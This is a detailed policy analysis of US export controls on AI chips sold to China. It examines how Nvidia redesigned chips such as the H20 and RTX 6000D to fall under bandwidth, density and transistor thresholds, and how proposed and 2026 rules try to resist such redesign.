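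Developers also use inference to train these models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the hardware's time, and Zhao and colleagues call inference speed a critical bottleneck in this work. A chip that is poor at conventional training can therefore contribute a great deal to a new model. Heavy use of inference can also raise a model's ability without taking its training over a compute threshold.

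By early 2024 Nvidia was taking orders for the H20, a chip it could sell to China because its low TPP and performance density put it just outside the limits introduced in October 2023. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's. When the limits were introduced, Patel and colleagues had predicted that Nvidia could not get around them, even with an entirely new design. They were right that it could not sell China another chip with the H100's arithmetic performance.

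### The April 2025 requirement

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's notice to investors, the requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308 chip.

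"Combination thereof" seems to be aimed at the mistake of 2022, when a chip could escape by falling short on one specification. But Nvidia's notice gives no formula, and a formula matters. The H20's memory and link speeds add up to 4,900 gigabytes per second. If officials simply added the two, a chip could have slower memory and faster links and still count as equal, although the two are not interchangeable. An exporter cannot work out from those words alone which chips are safe to sell. (A rule of January 2026 does state a figure for memory bandwidth, 6,500 gigabytes per second.)

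There is good reason to include links between chips in a rule about inference. When a mixture-of-experts model is spread over many chips, every token has to travel to its experts and back in each layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate how long this takes for V3, with 32 tokens per chip, nine experts per token and about 7,000 numbers per token. At 50 gigabytes per second, one round trip takes 121 microseconds. Two alternating batches double that, and 61 layers bring the total to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens a second for each user. At 900 gigabytes per second each way across all the chips, the limit would be about 1,200. Zhao and colleagues stress that these are theoretical ceilings, but the calculation shows that fast memory alone isn't enough for the largest models.

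Nvidia responded with slower memory. In August 2025, Reuters reported that a new chip for China, the RTX 6000D, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under a limit of 1,400 set in April. If that is right, officials had given Nvidia a much stricter limit than Nvidia's public notice suggested, since the H20's bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also replaced its gaming card for China, the RTX 5090D, with a "V2" that has the same number of processing cores but less memory (24 gigabytes instead of 32) and lower memory bandwidth (1,344 gigabytes per second instead of 1,792).

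These redesigns gave up more than the A800 and H800 had. By the simple bound, an RTX 6000D would generate 20 tokens a second with the 70-gigabyte model, about a third of the H20's rate. A buyer can make up the difference by splitting the model across three cards, which together read 4,194 gigabytes per second. At reported prices, three would cost around $21,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for an H20. They would also lose some time exchanging results because they have no NVLink. So the limit roughly doubled the price of generating text at a given speed, which a government or a large company could still pay.

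### Limiting the memory itself

Nvidia's best chips get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies joined by thousands of tiny vertical wires. Manufacturers place the stacks right beside the processor. American officials had already treated HBM as a warning sign in the October 2023 rule. According to CSET, the rule required chip factories to investigate any customer's design that combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors.

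In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate item. The metric is "memory bandwidth density", the bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the stack or its package in square millimetres. The threshold is 2. An HBM3 stack, the type in the H100, can deliver 819 gigabytes per second from about 120 square millimetres, a density of nearly 7. Each package of ordinary graphics memory in an RTX 5090 delivers 112 gigabytes per second from about 170 square millimetres, a density of 0.7.

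This threshold is better placed than most of those for processors. It falls in a wide gap between two technologies, and every kind of HBM then in production was far enough above it that a small change would not bring it under. To get an HBM3 stack below 2, a manufacturer would have to cut its bandwidth by 70 percent or more than triple the size of its package, and space beside a processor is scarce. The definition also applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standard, so memory with a different name or wiring is still covered. A designer could use ordinary memory instead, but matching the H20's memory bandwidth would take 36 of the RTX 5090's memory chips, and that card has 16.

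The control targets Chinese processors such as Huawei's Ascend series, which need imported HBM or a Chinese substitute. But it came late, as Patel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Chinese companies had stockpiled millions of stacks that year from the Korean manufacturers SK Hynix and Samsung. It also applies only to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer attaches HBM to a processor, the rules for processors apply, so in early 2025 a Chinese company could not freely import six stacks of HBM but could buy an H20 with the memory already attached.

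### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter to 27 April. Because of the licence requirement, it also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The administration changed course in July, which Fortune (2025) describes as part of a trade truce with China. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that licence reviews began in late July.

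Supporters of continued H20 sales argued that the chip was weak. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ranked it as Nvidia's fourth best and said that sales would keep Chinese developers attached to American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had called the export controls a failure in May, saying they had encouraged Chinese competitors and cut Nvidia's share of the market. On this view, a ban gives customers, revenue and software developers to Huawei in exchange for a brief delay.

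A group of former officials and policy experts replied in an open letter that July. They argued that the H20 was made for inference, which had produced much of the recent progress in reasoning models. They said selling it would strengthen Chinese AI and take scarce HBM away from American buyers.

Both descriptions of the chip are accurate. Lutnick's ranking makes sense for conventional training, where the H20 is several times slower than an H100, but it doesn't reflect the H20's strength at generating long answers. The critics can also overstate the H20's advantage, since it disappears when many users with short texts share the chip, and the chip is slow at processing prompts.

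The disagreement about Huawei is harder to settle because it depends on what Chinese companies would have used instead. If Huawei could have supplied enough chips, a ban would mostly have shifted profits from Nvidia to Huawei. McGuire's estimate that Huawei's 2025 output would provide at most about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's suggests that it couldn't, at least for some years, and the HBM control was meant to keep Huawei from catching up. The argument that chip sales keep Chinese companies attached to American technology also became weaker in August 2025, when Chinese officials urged companies not to buy the H20 after Washington had agreed to allow its sale.

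## Performance density

A limit on total processing performance (TPP) applies to each chip separately, so a buyer who can't get a fast chip can buy several slower ones. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) to prevent this "workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If a designer cuts a large chip into four equal pieces, each piece has a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so performance density stays the same.

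The October 2023 rule sorts data-centre chips into two tiers. Exporters need a licence to ship an upper-tier chip to China, and the bureau refuses these licences by default. The lower tier is for weaker chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. Their exporters must notify the bureau, which then has 25 days to demand a licence application. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets either of that tier's conditions.

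| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

*All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023) applies these conditions to nine chips. Google's TPUv4 has a TPP of 4,400, which is under the main threshold, but its density of 7.81 puts it in the upper tier. Nvidia's A100 has a density of 6.04, 2 percent above the upper density threshold. The V100, Nvidia's best chip of 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 2.45, so it falls in neither tier.

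### Which silicon counts

Only logic dies with "non-planar" transistors count towards the area. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel in the surface of the silicon. In most newer transistors, the channel stands up like a fin, which gives better control of the current in less space. Manufacturers switched to non-planar transistors at about the 16/14-nanometre generation. Planar silicon is cheap, so if it counted, a designer could lower a chip's performance density by adding a large piece of it to the package.

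BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) explains what counts toward die area in less obvious cases. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) doesn't count. Including the many layers of it in an H100 would cut that chip's performance density from 19 to about 3. Memory on the processor die, called SRAM, does count, because the exporter has to measure the whole die. If a designer stacks one logic die on another, both count.

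Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2023 that Nvidia could not get under the density limits by padding a chip with blank silicon, because the rule accounted for that. This is true of planar silicon, but unused area on an advanced die does count toward the die area used to calculate density, and so do circuits that the manufacturer has switched off.

### The H20 and the price of extra silicon

Nvidia built the H20 on the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100. It enabled 78 processing units instead of 132 and slowed their matrix arithmetic to about a quarter of the normal rate. TPP fell from 15,832 to 2,368 while the area stayed the same, so density fell from 19.4 to 2.9.

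The H20 meets none of the four conditions but comes close on two. Its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, and its performance density is 9 percent below 3.2. Patel and colleagues had expected the density limits to push Nvidia back to a chip like the V100. They were roughly right about density, since the H20 is only 19 percent denser than the V100.

The conditions also set a minimum silicon area for any chip that falls outside both tiers. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 has to keep its density below 3.2, so it needs at least 2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimetres. At 2,400 and above, the density limit is 1.6, so a chip just under 4,800 needs 3,000 square millimetres. Lithography machines can't print a die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so the designer would have to put four dies in one package. At the H100's density, a TPP of 4,800 would take about 250 square millimetres.

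Goujon and Kleinhans estimate that a 12-inch wafer holds 66 dies the size of an A100, or 600 the size of an iPhone processor (98 square millimetres). If 20 random defects each ruin one die, 46 large dies or 580 small ones still work. The table applies those figures to the H100, the H20 and two hypothetical chips.

| Chip | Working chips per wafer | TPP per chip | TPP per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
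| H100 | 46 | 15,832 | 728,000 |
| H20 | 46 | 2,368 | 109,000 |
| Four full-size dies, just under 4,800 | 11.5 | 4,799 | 55,000 |
| iPhone-size die, just under 1,600 | 580 | 1,599 | 927,000 |

To match 10,000 H100s, a buyer would need about 66,900 H20s, and TSMC would have to process about 1,450 wafers instead of 217. (It would need fewer if Nvidia could sell defective dies as H20s, since Nvidia switches off much of each die.) Slowing a chip's links, by contrast, takes no extra silicon, since a wafer of A800s has the same total TPP as a wafer of A100s. A density limit is therefore much harder to evade than the 2022 limit on link speed. As with the 1972 limit on radars, a designer who increases one factor has to give up some of the other.

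This ratio of almost seven greatly overstates how much more the buyer pays per unit of TPP. CSET estimated in 2020 that a wafer of this generation cost about $17,000, or $370 per working die, which is 3 to 4 percent of the H20's reported price. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives prices of around $150,000 for a server with eight H20s and $400,000 to $500,000 for one with eight H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The H20 server costs only 2 to 2.5 times as much per unit of TPP as the H200 server. Nvidia charges far less for the slowed-down die, so the density limits cost Nvidia and TSMC more than they cost the Chinese customer.

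### What density misses

Nvidia prepared two other chips for China alongside the H20, each just under a different threshold. One of them, the L20, uses the same die as the L40, a data-centre card with a performance density of 4.76. Nvidia cut the L20's TPP to about 1,910, which lowered its density to 3.14, just under the 3.2 threshold.

Nvidia's L2 avoids the density limits, despite a density of 5.2, because its TPP of about 1,540 is below the floor of 1,600. Nvidia made it by cutting the speed of the L4 by a fifth. The L4 is a small card with a TPP of about 1,940 on a die of 295 square millimetres. Its density of 6.6 put it in the upper tier, which surprised Patel and colleagues, who thought it far weaker than anything even China hawks wanted to restrict.

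A buyer can make up for the lost fifth with 25 percent more cards. The L2 poses little threat, because matching one H100 takes ten of them, each with slow memory and no fast link to the others. A chip designed for the gap would be more worrying. The last row of the wafer table shows that small dies rated just under 1,600 could get more performance out of a wafer than H100s do, mainly because defects ruin a smaller share of them. The density limits would not increase the amount of silicon these chips need for a given performance.

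Matching ten thousand H100s with such chips would still take 99,000 separate packages, each with its own memory and network connection. Each chip would also need its own circuit board, because American rules add up everything on a shared board. Designing a new chip for a market that officials can close by letter also looks like a poor investment. Goujon and Kleinhans read the October 2023 rules as a message to chip companies not to bother designing one. Nvidia responded by cutting down dies it already had.

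Some floor is necessary because a tiny chip can be as dense as a large one. Lowering the floor would narrow the gap but also cover more weak chips like the L4.

Density also doesn't measure how fast a chip can read its memory, so the H20 could combine a low density with faster memory than the H100's. The density limit could even push a designer towards a chip that is better at inference, because the area added to lower density can be filled with SRAM, which a chip can read much faster than HBM. At the H100's density, a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 takes about 123 square millimetres, and the designer needs another 627 to keep its density below 3.2. That extra area could hold a little over two gigabytes of SRAM, so some 30 to 35 such chips could hold a 70-gigabyte model entirely in SRAM.

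### Half of a flagship chip

Nvidia's B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. According to press reports in 2025, Nvidia planned a chip for China, the B30A, with one of those dies and four stacks. The B30A would have half the TPP, about 30,000 instead of 60,000, and half the die area. If each die measures about 800 square millimetres, both chips have a performance density of 37.5.

IFP says the B30A would exceed the American thresholds by more than 18 times, correctly comparing its TPP with the 1,600 limit in the second condition. But the B30A is also more than six times over the 4,800 limit that applies at any density, so officials don't need the density test to restrict it. Density starts to matter if the designer cuts the die further. A seventh of a B30A die would have a TPP of about 4,290 and would escape a rule that limited only TPP, but its density would keep it in the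 upper tier. The designer would have to cut the die into 19 pieces of about 42 square millimetres each to get under 1,600.

IFP estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 percent more than a cluster of B300s with the same peak speed and memory bandwidth. The buyer needs twice as many chips. IFP assumes that this doubles the cost of the network, raises the cost of servers by 10 percent and cuts the cost of energy by 20 percent. It takes each item's share of the total from Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters:

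0.71 × 1.1 (servers) + 0.19 × 2 (network) + 0.10 × 0.8 (energy) = 1.24

The result depends most on what Nvidia charges for a B30A server, which is also the least certain figure. Nobody had published a price for one, so IFP started from reported prices for single chips ($22,500 for the B30A and $53,000 for the B300) and scaled them up using the server prices of the H20 and H200. It estimated that a B30A server would cost 55 percent as much as a B300 server. At 45 percent, the whole cluster would cost only 10 percent more, and at 65 percent, it would cost 38 percent more.

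The energy figure also comes from the H20, which is a poor model for the B30A because it lost most of its arithmetic speed but none of its memory speed. This hardly matters, since the total would rise only to 1.26 if a B30A server used half as much power as a B300 server. The network assumption could overstate the extra cost, which would fall to about 5 percent if each half-size chip needed only half as much network capacity.

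IFP also assumes that developers would get the same share of peak speed from both clusters, because both chips have the same ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. But eight B30As hold half as much of a model as eight B300s, so more traffic would cross the slower network between servers, making the B30A cluster somewhat worse than IFP estimates. IFP, which opposes selling the chip, calls its numbers high-level estimates. Even at 38 percent, the penalty would be far smaller than the H20's, and a government could easily subsidise it.

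Under its January 2026 rule, BIS (2026) reviews licence applications for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule sets no limit on performance density. The B30A's reported TPP is too high to qualify for this review, but it would qualify if Nvidia disabled slightly more than 30 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Its density would then be about 26, well above the H100's. A full B300 slowed to the same TPP would not qualify, because its memory is too fast.

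### Stacked and mixed dies

Performance density made most sense when a processor was a single flat die made with one process. AMD's MI300X stacks eight compute dies of about 115 square millimetres each on four larger base dies, which are made with an older but still non-planar process. The base dies hold cache memory and links and do none of the AI arithmetic. The chip's TPP is about 20,900, so its performance density is 23 if only the compute dies count and 8.7 if the base dies count too. The MI300X needs a licence either way because its TPP is over 4,800, but for a slower chip of the same design, the choice of which dies to count could decide whether it needs one.

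Counting the die area on every level favours designers who stack dies. Two stacked dies of 400 square millimetres each, with a combined TPP just under 2,400, have a density of about 3.0 and escape the controls, although they take up half as much of the package as a flat chip of the same total area. The connections between them can also be shorter, which saves time and energy.

Mixing processes also makes padding cheaper. CSET estimates that a 16-nanometre wafer costs about $4,000, less than a quarter of the price of a 5-nanometre one. Its transistors are non-planar, so its area still counts in full towards the density calculation. The 627 square millimetres of padding in the earlier example would cost about $150 at 5 nanometres but only $35 at 16, before defects and packaging. Officials could reply that a nearly empty die isn't a logic die, but the designer could then put some cache on it.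 The chip's TPP would still be limited to 2,400, but cheap padding would remove most of the extra silicon cost, which is what a density limit adds to a plain TPP limit.

### Counting transistors

A chip foundry often can't calculate a customer's TPP. It receives a design file, which its contract may forbid it to analyse, and it may never see the finished product if another company does the packaging. Customers can also lie, and IFP cites reports that Huawei illicitly obtained 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC through 2024.

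BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore turned to "verifiable technical metrics". Since January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that any logic die from a 16/14-nanometre or newer process is an upper-tier data-centre chip. It can drop the presumption if the designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia and Apple. For other designers' chips, it can do so if it or an approved packaging company certifies that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

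The foundry estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The limit applies to the total for the package. The October 2023 warning sign of 50 billion transistors proved too high, because chips with fewer could meet the upper-tier conditions. A customer could also order dies with fewer than 50 billion transistors each and have another company combine them.

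The table uses IFP's figure of 141 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Estimated transistors (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 115 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 115 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 42 |
| iPhone-size die, just under 1,600 | 1,599 | 16 | 14 |

A larger die lowers performance density but raises the transistor estimate, so padding the die or switching off circuits doesn't help a designer evade the transistor test. The H20 gets the same transistor count as the H100, much as SALT II counted each missile as carrying the most warheads tested on its type. The foundry also knows the process and die area first-hand, but has to rely on the designer for TPP.

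The transistor test has two large weaknesses. First, it ignores what the transistors do, so Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor with 92 billion transistors, fails it. The list of approved designers exists partly to let such products through. Second, the test can miss small, dense chips. On the 5-nanometre process, 30 billion transistors fit into about 213 square millimetres, and at the H100's performance density a die of that size would have a TPP of about 4,100. Such a chip belongs in the upper tier, but it would pass the test with an accurate count just under the limit. BIS considers it very unlikely that a chip under the limit is an advanced AI chip. That may be true of chips already on the market, but it is less certain for a chip designed to pass the test.

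A transistor count can't show whether a designer is a front for somebody else, and officials have since put more weight on who the designer is. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, gives foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent company can matter too.

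## Testing a draft metric against redesign

Nvidia prepared a new chip for China within months of each American export limit: the A800 in 2022, the H20 in 2023 and the RTX 6000D in 2025. Someone drafting these limits could have used a datasheet, a rough model of the workload and some prices to predict most of the capabilities these chips would keep.

### The procedure

The drafter first identifies the workload that the rule should hinder, because cutting a chip's specifications can ruin it for training without affecting how well it generates text. The drafter then lists every parameter in the definition, including ones that look minor, such as die area or how the company markets the chip, and asks four questions about each.

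1. What does it cost the designer to lower it? Switching off part of an existing die costs almost nothing, while designing a new one for an advanced process can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.
2. How much of the workload's performance survives?
3. Can the buyer undo the cut after the sale?
4. Does buying more units restore the loss, and at what price?

A single number can summarise how much performance survives:

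loss ratio = percentage of performance lost ÷ percentage cut from the metric

At a ratio of 1, the chip loses as much capability as the datasheet suggests. Near 0, the designer can cut the metric with almost no loss of capability. A negative ratio means the redesigned chip does the job better than the original.

The drafter should assume that developers will tune their software for the redesigned chip. By the earlier calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model, cutting an H100's links from 450 gigabytes per second each way to 200, 100 or 50 leaves 83, 64 or 44 percent of its training speed. But that calculation assumes developers keep splitting matrices across chips. DeepSeek stopped doing so and got more arithmetic out of each H800 than Meta got out of each H100.

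A draft metric also needs to be tested on possible designs, not just existing chips. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for designs that comply with the American limits. Compared with a restricted baseline chip, their optimised designs processed prompts only 4 percent faster but generated text 27 percent faster. The limits left designers much more room to improve text generation than prompt processing.

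*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gives an example of a cut that did not last. Nvidia's driver software stopped RTX 4090 gaming cards from exchanging data directly, although the hardware could do it. A startup called Tiny Corp reverse-engineered the driver and in 2024 published a version without the block. A limit of this kind does not count as a cut under the test.

Price matters because most buyers of AI chips want more than one. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip when buyers can network the chips in similar ways. It estimates that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50 percent more than a cluster of B300s, the newer flagship, that is equally fast at 8-bit precision. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

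### Four of Nvidia's redesigns

The table applies the test to four pairs of chips. The RTX Pro 6000 is a workstation and server card from 2025, and the RTX 6000D is its version for China. Training speed is for eight chips in one server training the 70-billion-parameter model at half their peak speed. Text speed is the upper bound for one user of a model that fits on the chip.

| Redesign | Specification cut | Size of cut | Training speed kept | Text speed kept | Loss ratio |
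|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 → A800 | Links, 600 to 400 GB/s | 33% | 96% | 100% | 0.1 for training, 0 for text |
| H100 → H800 | Links, 900 to 400 GB/s | 56% | 83% | 100% | 0.3 for training, 0 for text |
| H100 → H20 | TPP, 15,832 to 2,368 | 85% | 17% | 119% | 1.0 for training, −0.2 for text |
| RTX Pro 6000 → 6000D | Memory bandwidth, 1,792 to 1,398 GB/s | 22% | 60% at most | 78% | 1.0 for text |

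The specifications are Nvidia's, except for the 6000D's bandwidth, which Reuters reported. The speeds are calculated, not measured. The 60 percent figure is an upper limit, because the full card has a TPP of about 8,000 and the 6000D's had to be below 4,800 for Nvidia to sell it in China without a licence.

Cutting link speed slowed the chips only a little. The slowdown was smallest on the A100, where slower arithmetic already took up most of the time, so the same limit on links has a larger effect as chips get faster. Cutting TPP slowed training a lot but did not slow text generation for a single user, though it does slow generation when many users with short texts share the chip. Cutting memory bandwidth slowed text generation a lot.

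Restoring the lost training speed takes about 4 percent more A800s or 20 percent more H800s, plus the cost of connecting them. It takes nearly six times as many H20s, but only about twice as much money, because H20 servers are much cheaper. For text, a buyer needs 28 percent more 6000Ds than full cards.

Results from real training runs are scarce. Gupta and colleagues found that the Chinese company Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, and they argue that better software can overcome limits on hardware. Tencent reported 52 billion active parameters and 7 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent of peak throughput, that would take about 85 days on either 5,000 H20s or 750 H100s. So Tencent trained a strong model on restricted chips, but it probably needed several times as many chips as it would have with H100s.

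The test starts from a workload because, in the table, the H20 is far worse than the H100 for training but better at generating text for one user. These results don't fit the claim by Gupta and colleagues that the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, or the claim by ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, that the two chips are comparable.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Economists have measured the same behaviour in the car industry. Japan gives each car a fuel-economy target that falls in steps as the car gets heavier, so a car just short of a step can earn an easier target by gaining a little weight. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) found far more vehicles right at the steps than they would expect if the steps didn't exist and weights were smoothly distributed. They estimate that carmakers responded to the rule by making 10 percent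 of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. The extra weight increased fuel use, which the rule was supposed to reduce, and made the cars more dangerous to other people on the road. Ito and Sallee put the cost at around $1 billion a year.

In their model, the distortion is larger when a firm gets more relief for changing an attribute and when the attribute is easier to change. The 2023 density conditions gave chip designers a similar incentive, with die area in place of weight. Nvidia did not have to enlarge a die for the H20, because the H100's was already big enough.

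In 2009 Japan added a subsidy for individual car models that beat the fuel-economy target for their weight. Carmakers could qualify by improving fuel economy or by adding weight to get a lower target, and Ito and Sallee used their choices to estimate what each change cost. A drafter can study chipmakers' responses to an earlier rule in the same way. In 2022 Nvidia could have taken the A100 outside the rule by cutting its TPP by 4 percent, but it cut the speed of the chip's links to other chips by a third. In the simple model, the two changes slow training by about the same amount. But slower links don't affect work that fits on one chip, and taking the H100 outside the rule through TPP would have meant reducing it by 70 percent.

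Several of Nvidia's chips for China also bunch within 2 percent of a limit. That doesn't prove that the limits failed, because one of these chips, the H20, lost more than four-fifths of its training speed in the redesign. A drafter can use bunching to detect that firms are designing to the number, but needs the loss ratio to judge whether that matters.

Ito and Sallee also found that, without credit trading between firms, weight-based targets were less expensive to meet than a single target for all cars would have been, because some cars are much harder to make efficient. Secondary conditions in chip rules, such as density or purpose, are similarly useful because they spare products that pose little danger. They work best when they depend on attributes that are hard to change.

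### Clauses against redesign

The 2022 rule would have resisted redesign much better if it had covered chips that reached either of its two thresholds, rather than only chips that reached both. Under the rule as written, Nvidia could avoid the controls by keeping an H100's links just under 600 gigabytes per second, and the chip would have kept 92 percent of its training speed. With the change, Nvidia would have had to get under both thresholds, and the best version of the H100 would have kept about 33 percent.

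The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress block chip exports to adversaries, takes this approach a long way. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, Roll Call (2026) reported. According to PRIA's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation, the House version covers a chip that meets any one of the following:

- a TPP of 4,800
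- a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second
- memory and interconnect bandwidth that add up to 1,700 gigabytes per second

The last condition stops a designer from setting both bandwidths close to their limits. A chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,390 and a link bandwidth of 1,090 passes each separate test but exceeds the limit on their sum by a wide margin. The RTX 6000D would pass all the bandwidth tests, since its ordinary server connection adds only about 128 to its memory bandwidth of 1,398.

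Each added condition also brings more harmless products under the controls. For example, the RTX 5090, a gaming card, exceeds the memory limit. The bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress, therefore excludes chips "not designed or marketed for use in data centers". This clause brings back the weak marketing test and, unlike the 2023 rule, sets no upper limit on the speed of an excluded chip.

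A similar-performance clause covers any product that does the job about as well as a listed one, whatever its specifications, so it can cover designs nobody has thought of yet. The April 2025 requirement for chips matching the H20 was such a clause, but it had no formula, so exporters couldn't apply it themselves. A better clause would name a workload and a price. For example, it might cover any chip that does at least half as much training per dollar as an H100. The A800 and H800 would clearly be covered, while the H20, which costs about twice as much for the same training, would be right at the threshold. Nvidia could take a chip out of the rule by raising its price, though that would also make the chip less attractive to buyers.

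The Senate version of the bill sets thresholds that depend on when a chip was first marketed. In the text Punchbowl News published, a chip is "restricted" if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 21. The H200 falls just outside, with a TPP of 15,832 and a density of 19.4. Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 face lower thresholds, such as a TPP of 4,800, according to PRIA's summary. Nvidia therefore couldn't avoid the restrictions by slowing a new chip to a TPP of 20,999. Tech Policy Press describes the clause as closing a "threshold-gaming loophole". Oddly, though, a new chip with a TPP of 5,000 would face tighter rules than an old one three times as fast. Officials would also need to define what counts as a new chip, as the SALT II negotiators had to do for new types of missile.

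Officials can also write to a company and require a licence for a particular product, as they did with the H20. A letter needs no formula and takes effect at once, but it usually comes after the product has been on sale for some time. The prospect of a letter should deter a company from spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a new die for China, but it does much less to deter one that can switch off parts of a die it already makes.

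### The January 2026 licensing rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the controls on some chips and also made redesign nearly pointless. Since 15 January 2026, case-by-case review has replaced the presumption of denial for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip over either limit stays under the presumption of denial, so joining the limits with "and" in this permission has the same effect as joining them with "or" in a prohibition.

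The limits alone would be easy to design around. AMD's MI325X falls just below them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit covers only DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, so a designer could add fast SRAM to the processor without its bandwidth counting. Bandwidth to memory that a chip reaches over a link can count as interconnect bandwidth, which exporters have to report but the rule doesn't limit.

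What stops this is a condition about sales. The exporter must show how many units of the chip it has shipped to customers in the United States, and exports to China are capped at half:

TPP exported to China ≤ 0.5 × TPP of the same chip shipped to US customers

Both sides are totals for one chip since it went on sale. The exporter identifies the chip by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, and has to explain any change in specifications since launch. The allowance is half of the chip's American sales, so a version made only for China has an allowance of zero.

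A company could try to boost American sales of a cut-down chip by discounting it. To sell 100,000 in China, it would first have to sell 200,000 in the United States, to customers who can buy the full version. If those customers wanted a discount of $10,000 per chip, each chip sold in China would have to cover $20,000 in discounts. According to the rule's introduction, a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule was published, but the binding text does not include that date. Under the binding text alone, a chip released later could qualify, but only if American customers wanted it and bought enough of it.

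The rule also requires an independent laboratory to confirm the specifications before each shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample of its own choosing. If every chip in a shipment were faster than declared, testing a handful would be enough to detect it. If only one chip in fifty were too fast, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 87 percent of the time.

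Such a test shows what a chip can do with the software it arrives with, so it can't rule out that somebody will later unlock more capability, as Tiny Corp did with the RTX 4090. That matters little for the H200, which is below the limits at full speed and has nothing to unlock, but it would matter a lot under a rule that allowed slowed-down chips.

Most of these chips come from Taiwan, and the law firm Covington (2026) notes that they would presumably have to enter the United States for the test, which would also incur a 25 percent tariff. Exports directly from other countries still face a presumption of denial.

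### Objections to the rule and to flexible clauses

Companies need to know what they may sell before they design it. ITIF objected that the government "goes too far" when it blocks the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with export rules. Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* reports that the Trump administration also scrapped a worldwide licensing framework in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect, and withdrew a planned replacement in March 2026. Officials could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the workload and prices they use and by ruling on a design before the company builds it. Uncertainty didn't stop Nvidia from making the H20, though some is useful if it discourages new designs for China.

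Flexible rules also give officials a lot of discretion. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, calls the January rule a statement of current policy because the administration can change it or approve faster chips at any time. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to speed up approvals. The House bill would give Congress 30 days to block a licence, which would add a check but make each decision more political.

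Broad rules can also cover products they aren't meant to control, such as gaming processors, a market worth $40 billion a year according to an article published on the CNAS website before the 2023 revision. A drafter can check for this in advance by applying the definition to a catalogue of existing products, as CSET did with more than 100 chips after the revision came out. Better metrics would also help. Ning and Wentzlaff found that when they combined performance limits with features of a chip's architecture, the spread in real performance among chips with similar scores was up to 42.4 times smaller than with arithmetic speed alone. They also propose using architectural features instead of how a chip is marketed to decide which rules apply.

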